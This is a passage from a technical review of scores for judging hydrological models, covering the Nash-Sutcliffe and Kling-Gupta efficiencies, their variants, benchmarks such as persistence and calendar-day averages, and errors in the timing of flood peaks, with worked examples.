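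MSE and NSE can disagree about which model is better when the models are tested on different data. A model with an MSE of 200 on a quiet period with a variance of 680 has an NSE of 0.71. Another, with an MSE of 400 on a stormy period with a variance of 4,000, has an NSE of 0.90, although its typical error is 1.4 times as large. *On the Mathematical Relationship* shows this with records from a mountain torrent in Taiwan, where adding more variable data raised the NSE without improving the predictions. A modeller can therefore raise the score by choosing the test period, and comparisons between rivers have the same problem.

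### Volume errors on rivers that vary a lot

The volume term in NSE measures the bias in units of the river's standard deviation. If the simulated mean is beta times the observed mean, then

$$\beta_n=\frac{\beta-1}{\sigma_o/\mu_o}$$

The denominator is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the flow divided by its mean, so a given percentage error in volume lowers the score less for a more variable river.

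The "too wet" simulation has 47% too much water and no other fault. Its NSE is 0.71 on the five-day flood, which has a coefficient of variation of 0.87. The same fault would give an NSE of 0.11 on a steadier river with a coefficient of 0.5, and 0.99 on the Brazos at Seymour, where the standard deviation is about four times the mean.

A forecast for a river like that could overestimate or underestimate a reservoir's supply by almost half without any sign of it in the NSE. This is a good reason to report the percent bias as well, as Moriasi and colleagues advise. Reporting it matters most in dry regions, where flow varies most relative to its mean and water managers can least tolerate the error.

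### The calendar-day average

The overall mean flow is a weak benchmark for any river with a regular yearly cycle. An alpine river, for example, runs low every winter and high every summer, so using the average flow for the date can give much better predictions than the overall mean, without any weather forecast.

To build this seasonal benchmark, take every year of the record except the one being forecast, and average the flows on each calendar day:

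$$b_t=\frac{1}{Y-1}\sum_{y\neq y(t)} o_{d(t),\,y}$$

Here $d(t)$ is the calendar day, $y(t)$ the year and $Y$ the number of years. Leaving out the current year keeps the benchmark from using the flow it has to predict. The model's benchmark efficiency (BE) replaces the flat line in the NSE formula with $b_t$:

$$\text{BE}=1-\frac{\sum_t (s_t-o_t)^2}{\sum_t (b_t-o_t)^2}=\frac{\text{NSE}-\text{NSE}_b}{1-\text{NSE}_b}$$

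where $\text{NSE}_b$ is the benchmark's own NSE. This is Nash and Sutcliffe's measure for a new model component, with the benchmark in place of the old model.

Schaefli and Gupta (2007), in *Do Nash values have value?*, applied the idea to three rivers in the Swiss Alps. They had calibrated a conceptual model on each one, and used the plain average of all years as the benchmark:

| River | NSE of the model | NSE of the calendar-day average | Benchmark efficiency |
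|---|---|---|---|
| Rhone | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Lonza | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Drance | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. Schaefli and Gupta report lower values (0.55, 0.62 and 0.22), which are inconsistent with their own NSEs but rank the rivers in the same order. The model has about the same NSE on all three rivers, but its squared error is 71% lower than that of the calendar-day average on the Lonza and only 38% lower on the Drance. In earlier work on these basins, some runs with the model's seven parameters drawn at random had an NSE above 0.9.

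Where rain drives the flow, the calendar is less helpful, so Schaefli and Gupta built another benchmark from the rain itself. They scaled the daily rainfall so that its total matched the river's volume, shifted it by a day or two and smoothed it with a moving average of several days. This benchmark has three adjustable numbers and does not represent soil, snow or evaporation. On the Leaf River in Mississippi it had an NSE of 0.54 in 1948 and 0.71 in 1978. A five-parameter conceptual model had an NSE of 0.87 in both years, but its benchmark efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.56 because the benchmark did better in 1978. Another model also had an NSE of 0.87 on a small Swiss river, where the smoothed rain had an NSE of only 0.16, so its benchmark efficiency was 0.85.

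The same NSE of 0.87 can therefore mean a large or a modest improvement over a very simple rule. Changing the benchmark doesn't alter the ranking of models on one river over one period, because every model's error is still divided by the same number. It only moves the zero point to a more informative level.

### The seasonal benchmark at 20,338 gauges

Alpine rivers are an extreme case. In *High Nash–Sutcliffe Efficiencies conceal poor simulations of interannual variance in seasonal regimes*, Ruzzante, Knoben and colleagues (2026) forecast each year's flow from the calendar-day average of the other years at 20,338 gauges worldwide. Each gauge had at least ten years of daily data. The median NSE was 0.11, so on most rivers the date alone predicts flow poorly. NSE was above 0.5 at 10% of the gauges. High values cluster in cold regions with yearly snowmelt and in the tropics, where flow follows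 the monsoon, and they exceed 0.8 in a few basins.

They also explain where these numbers come from. Flow varies partly with the season, partly from one year to the next and partly with individual storms. Ruzzante and colleagues split each record into these three components in such a way that their variances add up to the total. The NSE of the calendar-day average, before leaving any year out, is then exactly the seasonal share of the variance. A model's overall NSE is a weighted average of its NSE on each component, and the weights are the shares:

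$$\text{NSE}=w_{\text{seas}}\,\text{NSE}_{\text{seas}}+w_{\text{year}}\,\text{NSE}_{\text{year}}+w_{\text{irr}}\,\text{NSE}_{\text{irr}}$$

The seasonal cycle accounts for 86% of the variance in the flow of the Candeias River in Brazil. A model that reproduced the average year there but had no skill in predicting wet years, dry years or storms would have an NSE of 0.86.

Real models show some of this pattern. Ruzzante and colleagues compared the published simulations of 18 models, six of them LSTMs, on highly seasonal rivers, where the seasonal share was above one half, and on rivers where it was below one half. Every model had a higher NSE on the highly seasonal rivers, but 16 of the 18 were worse there at simulating the differences between years. They also checked whether 41 yearly statistics, such as the annual maximum and the mean flow in each month, rose and fell from year to year in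 the simulations as they did in the observations. In 80% of the combinations of model and statistic, the agreement was poorer on the highly seasonal rivers.

The comparison is between different sets of rivers, so it can't show that calibrating on squared error caused the weakness. Ruzzante and colleagues raise two other possible causes. Weather stations are scarce in the high mountains and the tropics, and many models leave out glacier change, which could drive differences between years. But the result does show that a high NSE on past flow is weak evidence for one of its common uses, judging whether a model can predict how a snow-fed river will respond to a warmer climate. The calendar-day average also scores highly, and it can't simulate any change.

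### Persistence

A forecaster with a working gauge has another cheap option, which is to forecast that the flow will stay as it was last measured. For a lead time of $L$ days, the efficiency against this persistence forecast is

$$\text{PE}=1-\frac{\sum_t (s_t-o_t)^2}{\sum_t (o_{t-L}-o_t)^2}$$

The persistence forecast is the river's own record shifted by $L$ days. Over a long record it has the right mean and the right variability, so alpha is 1 and $\beta_n$ is 0. Its correlation with the river is the correlation between flows $L$ days apart, written $\rho_L$. The formula for NSE then gives

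$$\text{NSE}_{\text{persistence}}=2\rho_L-1$$

If the correlation between one day's flow and the next is 0.95, using today's reading as tomorrow's forecast gives an NSE of 0.90. A model that forecasts one day ahead with an NSE of 0.87 looks good compared with the mean flow, but its PE is −0.3 because its squared error is larger than that from copying today's reading.

How hard persistence is to beat depends on the river and the lead time. On the Brazos, the seasonally adjusted autocorrelation of flow takes 7 to 52 days to fall below 0.37, depending on the gauge. If it falls exponentially, persistence has an NSE of 0.96 for tomorrow's flow at the slowest gauge and 0.73 at the fastest. A week ahead, the figures are 0.75 and −0.26. On the flashy five-day flood, persistence does so badly that the damped simulation has a PE of 0.85 on days 2 to 5 even though it misses the flood.

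A persistence forecast needs a river gauge, so a model for ungauged basins can be useful without beating persistence. For a flood service, beating persistence is a minimum requirement. A persistence forecast always shows a flood $L$ days late, and the calendar-day average never shows an unusual flood. A model can beat both by simulating the slow decline in flow after each storm more accurately, and still be useless for warnings. Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019), in *Inherent benchmark or not?*, call for modellers to state their benchmarks explicitly and to choose them according to the purpose of the model.

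### How NSE became the standard

*River flow forecasting through conceptual models part I* has more than 18,000 citations. Melsen, Puy and colleagues (2025), in *The rise of the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency in hydrology*, traced how this came about. As computers got faster, models and the scores for judging them multiplied, and hydrologists needed to settle on a few scores. In 1990 a committee recommended NSE together with two other measures. One of the main developers of SWAT, a widely used model of river basins, adopted only NSE, and the growing use of SWAT then cemented NSE's position. Melsen and colleagues conclude that NSE owes its dominance more to tradition than to any proof that it is technically better.

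*Lock-ins and path dependency in evaluation metrics used for hydrological models* (Melsen, Puy and Saltelli, 2024), a conference paper from the same project, reports that NSE is part of hydrology's culture and doesn't appear in neighbouring fields. *A signal-processing-based interpretation of the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency* (Duc and Sawada, 2023) likewise describes it as uncommon in other environmental sciences. Weather forecasters do use the same formula, but they call it a "skill score".

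Koutsoyiannis (2025), in *When are models useful?*, maintains that NSE is still the best single measure of a model's fit, despite some problems, and credits it with hydrologists' habit of testing models against reality before using them. This defence has some force, since few other fields include a comparison with a baseline in their most common score. But hydrologists usually keep the 1970 baseline, even on rivers where a better one is easy to calculate.

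### What "satisfactory" rests on

Many papers turn an NSE into a verdict with the grades that Moriasi and colleagues published in 2007. They wrote them for monthly flows. The last column converts the RSR limit of each grade into an NSE:

| Grade | NSE | RSR | NSE at the RSR limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | above 0.75 | up to 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Good | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Satisfactory | 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.51 |
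| Unsatisfactory | 0.50 or less | above 0.70 | below 0.51 |

The top RSR limit comes from an earlier rule of thumb that an RMSE below half the standard deviation is low. Moriasi and colleagues relaxed it in two steps to get the other limits. For NSE, they reviewed earlier modellers' ratings, which conflict. One group required an NSE above 0.80 for a satisfactory model, while another accepted anything above 0.40. One study rated values above 0.65 "very good", and another rated them "satisfactory".

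They also collected the scores that published models had reached. For streamflow outside the calibration period, the median NSE was 0.67 for daily flow (128 values) and 0.63 for monthly flow (70 values), so the typical published model passes a limit of 0.50. The limit reflects what modellers had achieved and were used to accepting, and its derivation did not consider how large an error a flood service or a reservoir manager can tolerate.

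Moriasi and colleagues chose NSE partly because many papers reported it, which gave them values to compare. They wrote that efficiency measured against a persistence forecast can clearly show when a model is poor, but they left it out of their recommendations because few people had used it.

Their advice is more careful than the way people use the grades. They tell modellers to tighten or relax the limits to suit the project and the quality of the data, and to look at the hydrograph before calculating anything. For single floods, they recommend checking the height and time of the peak, the volume and the shape of the recession. *Establishing performance criteria for evaluating watershed-scale sediment and nutrient models* (2025) extends the method, using published results to set limits between 0.30 and 0.45 for "satisfactory" daily simulations of sediment and nutrients. *HydroTuring* (2026),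 a benchmark that tests whether hydrological models conserve mass and energy, still lists NSE and KGE as the field's standard scores and notes that neither checks the physics inside a model.

Some forecasts that involve no hydrology pass the 0.50 limit when it is applied to daily flow. At one in ten of the gauges that Ruzzante and colleagues studied, the average flow for each calendar day would count as a satisfactory forecast. The damped simulation of the five-day flood misses the flood but would count as good, with an NSE of 0.71.

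## Kling-Gupta efficiency: correlation, variability and volume in one number

The damped, too wet and jumbled simulations of the five-day flood have different faults but the same NSE, 0.71. NSE also favours simulations that vary too little. In their 2009 paper on decomposing the squared error, Gupta and colleagues combined NSE's three components (correlation, variability and bias) in a different way and called the result the Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE). They wrote that they meant it only to illustrate the problems of squared error, but hydrologists adopted it, and it is now a standard score alongside NSE.

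### The distance from the ideal point

NSE measures bias in units of the river's standard deviation. Gupta and colleagues replaced this with beta, the ratio of mean simulated flow to mean observed flow, so that all three components have an ideal value of 1. A simulation is then a point in a space with the axes r, alpha and beta, and a perfect simulation lies at (1, 1, 1). KGE is one minus the straight-line distance between the two points:

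$$\text{KGE}=1-\sqrt{(r-1)^2+(\alpha-1)^2+(\beta-1)^2}$$

The damped simulation has r = 0.954, alpha = 0.509 and beta = 0.933. The squared deviations from 1 are 0.002, 0.241 and 0.004, which add up to 0.248 before rounding. The square root is 0.498, so the KGE is 1 − 0.498 = 0.50. The table adds the other simulations from earlier sections, including the otherwise perfect flood that arrives one day late and the flat line at the observed mean.

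| Simulation | r | alpha | beta | NSE | KGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Too wet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.47 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Jumbled | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| One day late | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.94 | 0.03 |
| Flat line | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.41 |

KGE separates the three simulations that NSE could not, and ranks the one that misses the flood last. But the distance depends mostly on the worst component. Alpha accounts for 97% of the squared distance in the damped simulation, so fully correcting its timing and volume would raise its KGE only from 0.502 to 0.509.

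For a given r, KGE is highest when alpha and beta are both 1, where it equals r, so flattening the hydrograph no longer improves the score. Gupta and colleagues calibrated their model of Austria's Pitten River once on NSE and once on KGE. Switching from NSE to KGE moved r from 0.863 to 0.866, alpha from 0.899 to 1.004 and beta from 1.028 to 1.016, all closer to 1. KGE rose from 0.828 to 0.865, but NSE fell from 0.742 to 0.730. The same happened on two other rivers, the Zaya and the Glan.

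KGE only partly corrects the underestimation of floods. The slope of simulated on observed flow is $r\alpha$, which equals $r$ at the best KGE and $r^2$ at the best NSE. On the Pitten, moving from the best NSE to the best KGE raised this slope from 0.77 to 0.87. It also lowered the slope of observed on simulated flow from 0.96 to 0.86, so the highest simulated flows were now too high on average. Any rescaling of the simulation involves this trade-off, which also matters when KGE is the training loss. Tyralis and Papacharalampous work out a form of linear regression for that loss.

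### Zero is not the mean-flow benchmark

The last row of the table shows the result that Knoben and colleagues published in 2019. A flat line at the observed mean has beta = 1 and alpha = 0. Its correlation is undefined, because it never varies, and they set it to 0 on the grounds that the line has no relationship with the river's ups and downs. The KGE is then

$$1-\sqrt{(0-1)^2+(0-1)^2+(1-1)^2}=1-\sqrt{2}\approx-0.41$$

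Many modellers had carried zero over from NSE as the threshold for beating a constant forecast of the mean flow, but a model with a KGE of −0.2 is still nearer to the ideal point than that forecast is. Knoben and colleagues list papers that count only basins with a positive KGE as successes, or switch a map's colours at zero. Knoben's own paper from the year before is among those that hide negative values.

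That comparison holds only on KGE's own measure, however. The flood that comes one day late has a higher KGE than the flat line but a far lower NSE. The opposite can happen on a river whose standard deviation is five times its mean. If a simulation there adds 1.5 times the mean flow to every day and is otherwise perfect, beta is 2.5 and KGE is −0.5, worse than the flat line, while NSE is 0.91. Knoben and colleagues did similar sums with real records from three US rivers, adding a constant to the observed flow:

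| Standard deviation ÷ mean of the river | Added volume | NSE | KGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 39% | −0.95 | 0.61 |
| 2.06 | 40% | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 5.00 | 97% | 0.96 | 0.03 |

A hydrologist who has learned over the years what a good NSE looks like therefore can't apply that experience to KGE. Nor does KGE come with a benchmark of its own. Knoben and colleagues want modellers to choose one explicitly, and they rescale KGE in the same way that benchmark efficiency rescales NSE:

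$$\text{KGE}_{\text{skill}}=\frac{\text{KGE}-\text{KGE}_b}{1-\text{KGE}_b}$$

With the flat line as the benchmark, $\text{KGE}_b$ is −0.41. *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall-Runoff Modeling* (2026), which describes a mass-conserving neural network, reports its results in the rescaled form. Rescaling turns the damped simulation's 0.50 into 0.65, so readers comparing two papers have to check which form each one uses. The original is also easier to interpret, because if r and alpha are 1, a KGE of 0.95 means that the volume is wrong by 5%. The rescaled number can't be read directly as a volume error.

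Persistence, which uses the latest reading as the forecast, is a much harder benchmark to beat than the flat line. Its alpha and beta are 1 over a long record, so its KGE is simply the correlation between flows one lead time apart. If that correlation is 0.95 from one day to the next, a model with a seemingly excellent KGE of 0.90 for tomorrow's flow scores lower than persistence.

### Errors of opposite sign cancel

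Beta compares two averages and alpha compares two spreads, so an overestimate in one part of the record can offset an underestimate in another. Cinkus, Mazzilli and colleagues (2023), in *When best is the enemy of good*, tested how much this matters. They used two identical artificial floods, one after the other, as the observed record. They then multiplied each flood separately by one of 361 factors between 0.44 and 2.29, which gave 130,321 simulations.

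In one of them the first flood is 25% too low and the second is perfect. In another the first flood is again 25% too low, and the second is 20% too high. KGE in the table follows from the components that Cinkus and colleagues report:

| Simulation | r | alpha | beta | KGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% too low, then perfect | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 25% too low, then 20% too high | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

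The simulation that gets both floods wrong scores higher. Its beta is 0.975, the average of 0.75 and 1.2, which is closer to 1 than the 0.875 of the simulation with a perfect second flood, the average of 0.75 and 1. The extra error lowers r by only 0.03. For every possible error in the first flood, KGE and the six variants tested ranked at least one simulation with two wrong floods above the one with a perfect second flood. NSE and an index based on absolute errors never did so, because squared and absolute errors can't cancel.

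The simulation with two wrong floods has the higher KGE, and whether that is a mistake depends on the use. It is the better guide for a reservoir that stores both floods, because its total volume is 2.5% below the river's, compared with 12.5% for the other simulation. For a flood service it is worse, and KGE will mislead a reader who takes it as a grade for the whole hydrograph.

Cinkus and colleagues also compared two models of the Unica springs in Slovenia, a neural network and a conceptual model. The springs drain about 820 square kilometres, much of it limestone. They scored both models on a single year and deliberately chose a run of the conceptual model with marked cancelling errors.

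| Model | r | alpha | beta | KGE | NSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Conceptual model | 0.92 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

(KGE and NSE are again calculated from the published components.) The conceptual model gets the total volume exactly right only because its large overestimates of the February and September floods cancel its underestimates of the March and May floods. Its total absolute error is 16% larger than the network's. Cinkus and colleagues consider the network better, but acknowledge that they judged this partly by eye.

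The springs are weaker evidence against KGE than the artificial floods. The network's alpha of 0.78 is far below its r of 0.95, so it flattens the hydrograph much more than minimising squared error would, and the KGE penalty is justified. The example does show that a beta of 1.00 can be accidental.

### When the mean is close to zero

Beta divides by the observed mean, so a small error can make it very large when that mean is close to zero. Koutsoyiannis calls the term "pathological" for this reason, and gives the example of series that record departures from an average, whose mean is zero by construction. A river's mean discharge is positive, so the problem rarely arises with ordinary flow data. It does arise when modellers take logarithms of the flows, as they often do to give low flows more weight.

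The KGE of log-transformed flows depends on the units of flow. Suppose that a river's flow in cubic metres per second has a mean natural logarithm of 0.05, and that a simulation is about 10% too high every day, which makes each simulated logarithm 0.1 too high. The correlation and the spread of the logarithms are perfect, but beta, the ratio of the means, is 0.15/0.05, or 3, so the KGE is −1. Converting both series to litres per second adds log 1000, or 6.91, to every logarithm, so beta becomes 7.06/6.96 and the KGE rises to 0.99. NSE on the logarithms doesn't change with the units, because it depends on differences, in which the added constant cancels.

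Santos, Thirel and Perrin (2018), in *Pitfalls in using log-transformed flows within the KGE criterion*, calibrated a four-parameter conceptual model for 240 French basins on untransformed flow from 2005 to 2009 and tested it on the following four years. When they calculated KGE from the logarithms of flow, some basins, those where the mean logarithm was near zero, had extremely negative scores. The same simulations had quite normal scores on untransformed flow. Switching the units to litres per second generally raised the log-based scores.

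Rivers that sometimes run dry add another difficulty, since zero has no logarithm. The usual remedy is to add a small constant, such as a hundredth of the mean flow, to every value. NSE on the logarithms stabilizes as this constant gets smaller, but Santos and colleagues found that KGE fluctuated with no trend.

They recommend against combining KGE with logarithms. Square roots avoid all of these problems but shift less weight to low flows. The inverse of the flow gives low flows the most weight but needs a fix for zeros. A modified power transformation comes close to the logarithm and doesn't depend on the units, though it can still go wrong for some averages. Kling, one of the inventors of KGE, told them that after any transformation, beta no longer measures the error in the amount of water.

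### Equal weights are a choice

The formula counts a deviation of 0.1 in r the same as a 10% error in volume or a 10% error in variability. Nothing in hydrology fixes this exchange rate. The formula also treats errors in volume unevenly, because simulating half the true volume moves beta by 0.5 and simulating double the volume moves it by 1. Gupta and colleagues gave a version with adjustable scaling factors:

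$$\text{KGE}_s=1-\sqrt{s_\beta^2\,(1-\beta)^2+s_\alpha^2\,(1-\alpha)^2+s_r^2\,(1-r)^2}$$

With all three factors at 1, the too wet simulation scores 0.53 and the damped one 0.50. Someone who cares mainly about volume might set $s_\beta$ to 2, which gives 0.06 for the too wet simulation and 0.49 for the damped one. Someone who cares about floods might instead set $s_\alpha$ to 2, which lowers the damped simulation to 0.01. At the Unica springs, Cinkus and colleagues had to multiply the deviation in r by 4 before the neural network came out ahead. The formula squares this factor, so an error in correlation counts 16 times as heavily.

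A scaling factor has no effect on a component that is already perfect. Knoben and colleagues suggest that weighting alpha by 5 would raise the KGE of their most variable river, where the simulation has 97% too much water, from 0.03 to 0.81. With the formula above, it stays at 0.03, because alpha is 1 there and the factor multiplies zero. Getting 0.81 requires reducing the factor on beta to 0.2, which gives volume errors less weight. Raising the score is reasonable, because the simulated peaks on that river are almost exactly right.

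Few modellers use the factors. In 2023, Cinkus and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that had changed them.

In the January 2025 paper in *Water* that defends NSE, Koutsoyiannis calls KGE "a rather arbitrary expression" because it follows from a decision to measure a distance, whereas NSE follows from the definition of squared error. He finds it useful to see the three components separately but doubts that combining them adds anything.

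Koutsoyiannis also criticises KGE as less sensitive than NSE. When alpha and beta are 1, KGE is r and NSE is $2r-1$, so a gap of 0.10 between two models in NSE shrinks to 0.05 in KGE. This objection is weak, because rescaling does not change the ranking of such models. The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer, because the weights do change rankings. But the alternative he derives with "some mathematical meaning", an efficiency based on absolute error, is highest when alpha equals r, so it would bring back the preference for flattened hydrographs that KGE was designed to remove.

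### The variants and what each repairs

If a model overestimates every flow by 20%, alpha and beta are both 1.2, so the same error enters KGE twice. The score is $1-\sqrt{0.2^2+0.2^2}$, or 0.72. In 2012, Kling and colleagues replaced alpha with gamma, the ratio of the simulated to the observed coefficient of variation, which equals alpha divided by beta. Gamma is 1 in this example, so the score rises to 0.80.

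The 2012 version has the reverse weakness, because it counts a constant error twice. When a model adds the same amount of water every day, as the too-wet simulation does, the spread of flows is right and alpha is 1, but gamma is 1/1.47, or 0.68. The 2012 version suits errors that grow with the flow, and the 2009 version suits errors that stay constant.

A 2018 variant by Pool and colleagues, which they introduced in *Evaluating model performance*, deals with outliers and skew. The ordinary correlation and standard deviation depend heavily on a few large floods. The variant keeps beta and, as the documentation of hydroGOF's *KGEnp* explains (hydroGOF is a package of scores for the R programming language), replaces the other two components. For r it uses the Spearman correlation, which compares the ranks of the days and ignores how large the flows are. For alpha it sorts each series from highest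 to lowest flow, divides by the total, and measures how far the two sorted curves overlap:

$$\alpha_{NP}=1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|\frac{s_{(k)}}{n\bar{s}}-\frac{o_{(k)}}{n\bar{o}}\right|$$

Here $s_{(k)}$ and $o_{(k)}$ are the $k$-th largest simulated and observed flows. These are the scores of the three five-day simulations under each version:

| Simulation | 2009 version | 2012 version | Non-parametric version |
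|---|---|---|---|
| Damped | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Too wet | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Jumbled | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The damped simulation ranks last, second or first, depending on the version of the score. Five days are far too few for a real test, but the reasons for these differences also apply to longer records. The damped simulation puts the days in the right order by flow, so its Spearman correlation is 1. The jumbled simulation gets the flood exactly right but puts the small flows in the wrong order, and in the ranking a mix-up between 10 and 20 cubic metres per second counts as much as one between 30 and 80. A score that resists outliers also gives less weight to floods, because floods are the outliers in a record of daily flow.

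Other variants repair one fault and cause another. In 2021, Tang and colleagues went back to measuring bias in units of the standard deviation. This cures the trouble with means near zero, and the log-flow example above would score the same in either unit, but large volume errors on very variable rivers are again almost invisible. The Liu mean efficiency of 2020 replaces r and alpha with their product, the slope of simulated on observed flow, in order to get floods to their full height:

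$$\text{LME}=1-\sqrt{(r\alpha-1)^2+(\beta-1)^2}$$

A simulation with a correlation of only 0.5 gets a perfect LME score if it varies twice as much as the river and has the right volume. At the Unica springs, the conceptual model with the cancelling errors has an LME of 0.99.

hydroGOF now offers six functions with KGE in their names, among them one for low flows and one built on the "knowable moments" that Koutsoyiannis proposes. Authors also mix the versions up. *A Hybrid Machine Learning Framework for Improved Short-Term Peak-Flow Forecasting* (2026) attributes the coefficient of variation to the 2009 version and the ratio of standard deviations to the 2012 one, which is the wrong way round. A paper that reports "KGE" should print the formula.

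### The Model Fidelity Metric

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Model Fidelity Metric (MFM)*, keep the idea of a distance from an ideal point and replace all three components. Each new component runs from 0 to 1. Accuracy is based on the mean absolute error divided by the mean observed flow, a ratio that they call NMAE:

$$\omega=\cos\!\left(\frac{\theta}{c}\right)e^{-\text{NMAE}}$$

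The angle $\theta$ is the time lag between the two series in their dominant cycle, and $c$, normally 4, controls how much a lag costs. Variability compares the entropy of the two series, a measure of how evenly the flows spread over the bars of a histogram. Distribution similarity is the share of the two histograms that overlaps. With $\varphi$ for variability and $\eta$ for similarity,

$$\text{MFM}=1-\sqrt{\frac{(\omega-1)^2+(\varphi-1)^2+(\eta-1)^2}{3}}$$

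Absolute errors can't cancel, so in a repeat of the two-flood test the MFM scored the simulation with one perfect half higher, while KGE scored the one with two wrong halves higher. The MFM is also steadier when a river's flow hardly varies. Wu and colleagues made up a 100-day example in which simulated and observed flow are both 1 until the last day, when the simulated flow is 1.01 and the observed flow is 0.99. The MFM is 0.83, but NSE is −3.04 and KGE is −1.00 because both depend on the tiny variation on that one day.

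This steadiness can hide important errors, as Wu and colleagues' scores for an existing conceptual model on rivers across the United States show. On one river that is nearly dry most of the time, the model simulated a flood in April 2009 at more than five times its true size. NSE was −8.43, KGE −1.39 and the MFM 0.60. An MFM of 0.60 may be fair for everyday conditions, but that flood is the most important event in the record for a flood service. On another river, the simulation lagged by about a day. KGE was 0.44 and the MFM 0.81, and the lag reduced the accuracy component by only 0.1%, presumably because one day is a small part of a yearly cycle.

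Variability and distribution similarity don't depend on the order of the days. Wu and colleagues consider simulated flows drawn at random from the same skewed distribution as the river's flows, but independent of them. Those two components are then perfect, accuracy is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and the MFM is 0.635, which falls in the "good" range of 0.6 to 0.8 on their scale. With stricter settings, the MFM is 0.56. The random simulation scores 0 on KGE and −1 on NSE.

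They present the MFM as a complement to NSE and KGE, and still recommend the older scores for diagnosing particular errors and extreme events. This is sensible, because the MFM avoids some absurd results as an overall score for a land-surface model but offers little support for claims about floods.

### Reporting r, alpha and beta

Gupta and colleagues advised modellers to report correlation, variability and bias alongside any single score, and even Koutsoyiannis, who rejects KGE, sees value in the separate numbers. Anyone who calculates KGE already has them. A reservoir manager can look at beta without anyone having to agree on weights. A flood service learns very little from "KGE 0.50", but it can recognise a flattened hydrograph from "r 0.95, alpha 0.51, beta 0.93".

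Reporting the three components separately doesn't stop errors from cancelling. The simulation with one flood 25% too low and the other 20% too high has components of 0.96, 1.01 and 0.98, all of which look excellent. Reporting MAE or NSE as well would help, since neither lets errors offset each other, and so would calculating beta for each year, season or flood. A few extreme days can also shift all three components, so small differences between models may mean nothing.

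The correlation is the least informative of the three, because it combines every error of timing and shape. The simulated flood that is perfect except for coming one day late has an r of 0.03, with alpha and beta at 1. If the same flood comes one day early, so that the simulated flow is 20, 80, 30, 10 and 10, all three numbers are the same. But people relying on the early simulation would leave their homes a day too soon, while people relying on the late one would still be there when the water arrived.

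## Errors in the timing and height of flood peaks

A forecast can predict a flood correctly except for its timing. This error lowers NSE and KGE sharply on rivers that rise and fall fast but hardly at all on slow ones, so hydrologists also measure errors in the timing and height of peaks directly.

### The double penalty

Suppose a small river is dry for nine of ten time steps and carries 10 cubic metres per second in the other. One forecast predicts a flood of the right size one step late. A second predicts the mean flow, 1 cubic metre per second, at every step, and a third predicts no flow.

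| Forecast | MSE | MAE | NSE | KGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right flood, one step late | 20 | 2 | −1.22 | −0.11 |
| Constant at the mean | 9 | 1.8 | 0 | −0.41 |
| No flood | 10 | 1 | −0.11 | −0.73 |

The late forecast is wrong by 10 twice, once when the river flooded and again at the next step, when the river was dry. The squared errors total 200, giving an MSE of 20. The forecast of no flood is wrong only once. Weather forecasters call this the double penalty, because one timing mistake counts as both a missed flood and a false alarm. It also affects absolute error, on which the forecast of no flood scores much better because the median flow is zero.

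KGE ranks the forecast with the late flood highest. Its mean and variability match the observations exactly, so only its correlation of −0.11 lowers the score. The other two KGE values again use 0 for the undefined correlation of a constant forecast. This order would suit an engineer deciding how high to build a flood wall, but none of the three forecasts would help a family that needs a few hours' notice.

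None of these scores would change if the flood came six steps late instead of one. The height of a late flood does matter, though. If the late forecast has a flood of height $h$, its MSE is

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{10^2+h^2}{10}=10+\frac{h^2}{10}$$

Suppose a ten-step record has zero flow except for a one-step flood of 10, and a model forecasts that flood one step late. The MSE is 32.5 if the forecast peak is 15, 20 if it is 10 and 12.5 if it is 5. Calibrating a model on squared error will therefore shrink its floods if they always come a step late, even if their height was right to begin with.

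Real floods last longer than one time step, so a slightly late simulation still overlaps with the observed flood. *Series distance* (Ehret and Zehe, 2011) took a triangular flood that lasts 17 hours and peaks at 100 cubic metres per second, shifted it by up to 20 hours either way and multiplied its height by factors from 0 to 2. The RMSE rose steeply over the first few hours of delay, changed little after about 10 hours and stayed the same from 18 hours on, when the two floods no longer overlapped. When the timing was wrong, overestimating the flood gave a higher RMSE than underestimating it. A short flood that comes one day late can therefore have the same RMSE as one that comes a week late.

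### High scores for a forecast that is always late

On slow rivers, a forecast can score well even if it mistimes every peak. A persistence forecast, which predicts that tomorrow's flow will equal today's, shows each peak exactly one day late. If the correlation $\rho$ between one day's flow and the next is 0.95, this forecast has an NSE ($2\rho-1$) of 0.90 and a KGE (equal to $\rho$) of 0.95.

Suppose the flow of such a river rises and falls as a smooth wave, and a forecast is late but otherwise perfect. A delay of one day in a 20-day wave is 18 degrees of the cycle. The cosine of 18 degrees is 0.95, which gives an NSE of 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90. NSE would fall to zero only at a delay of 3.3 days. On the ten-step river, a delay of one step lowered NSE to −1.22. A reader therefore can't infer from NSE how late a model's floods are without some knowledge of how long floods on that river last.

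A persistence forecast repeats the latest observed flow, so it signals a flood only when the water arrives. Its high score fairly reflects its usefulness to a manager filling a reservoir, but not to a flood-warning service.

Models that use recent gauge readings as inputs can drift towards this behaviour. *A Hybrid Machine Learning Framework for Improved Short-Term Peak-Flow Forecasting* describes a system of decision trees that forecasts flow six hours ahead from the latest rain and flow. Its KGE is above 0.90 in 71% of 857 basins in central Europe, but its forecast peaks tend to come late. Peaks forecast by the European Flood Awareness System, a continent-wide physics-based system, are often slightly early. A KGE above 0.90 is not hard to achieve at this lead time, because persistence reaches it wherever flows six hours apart have a correlation above 0.90.

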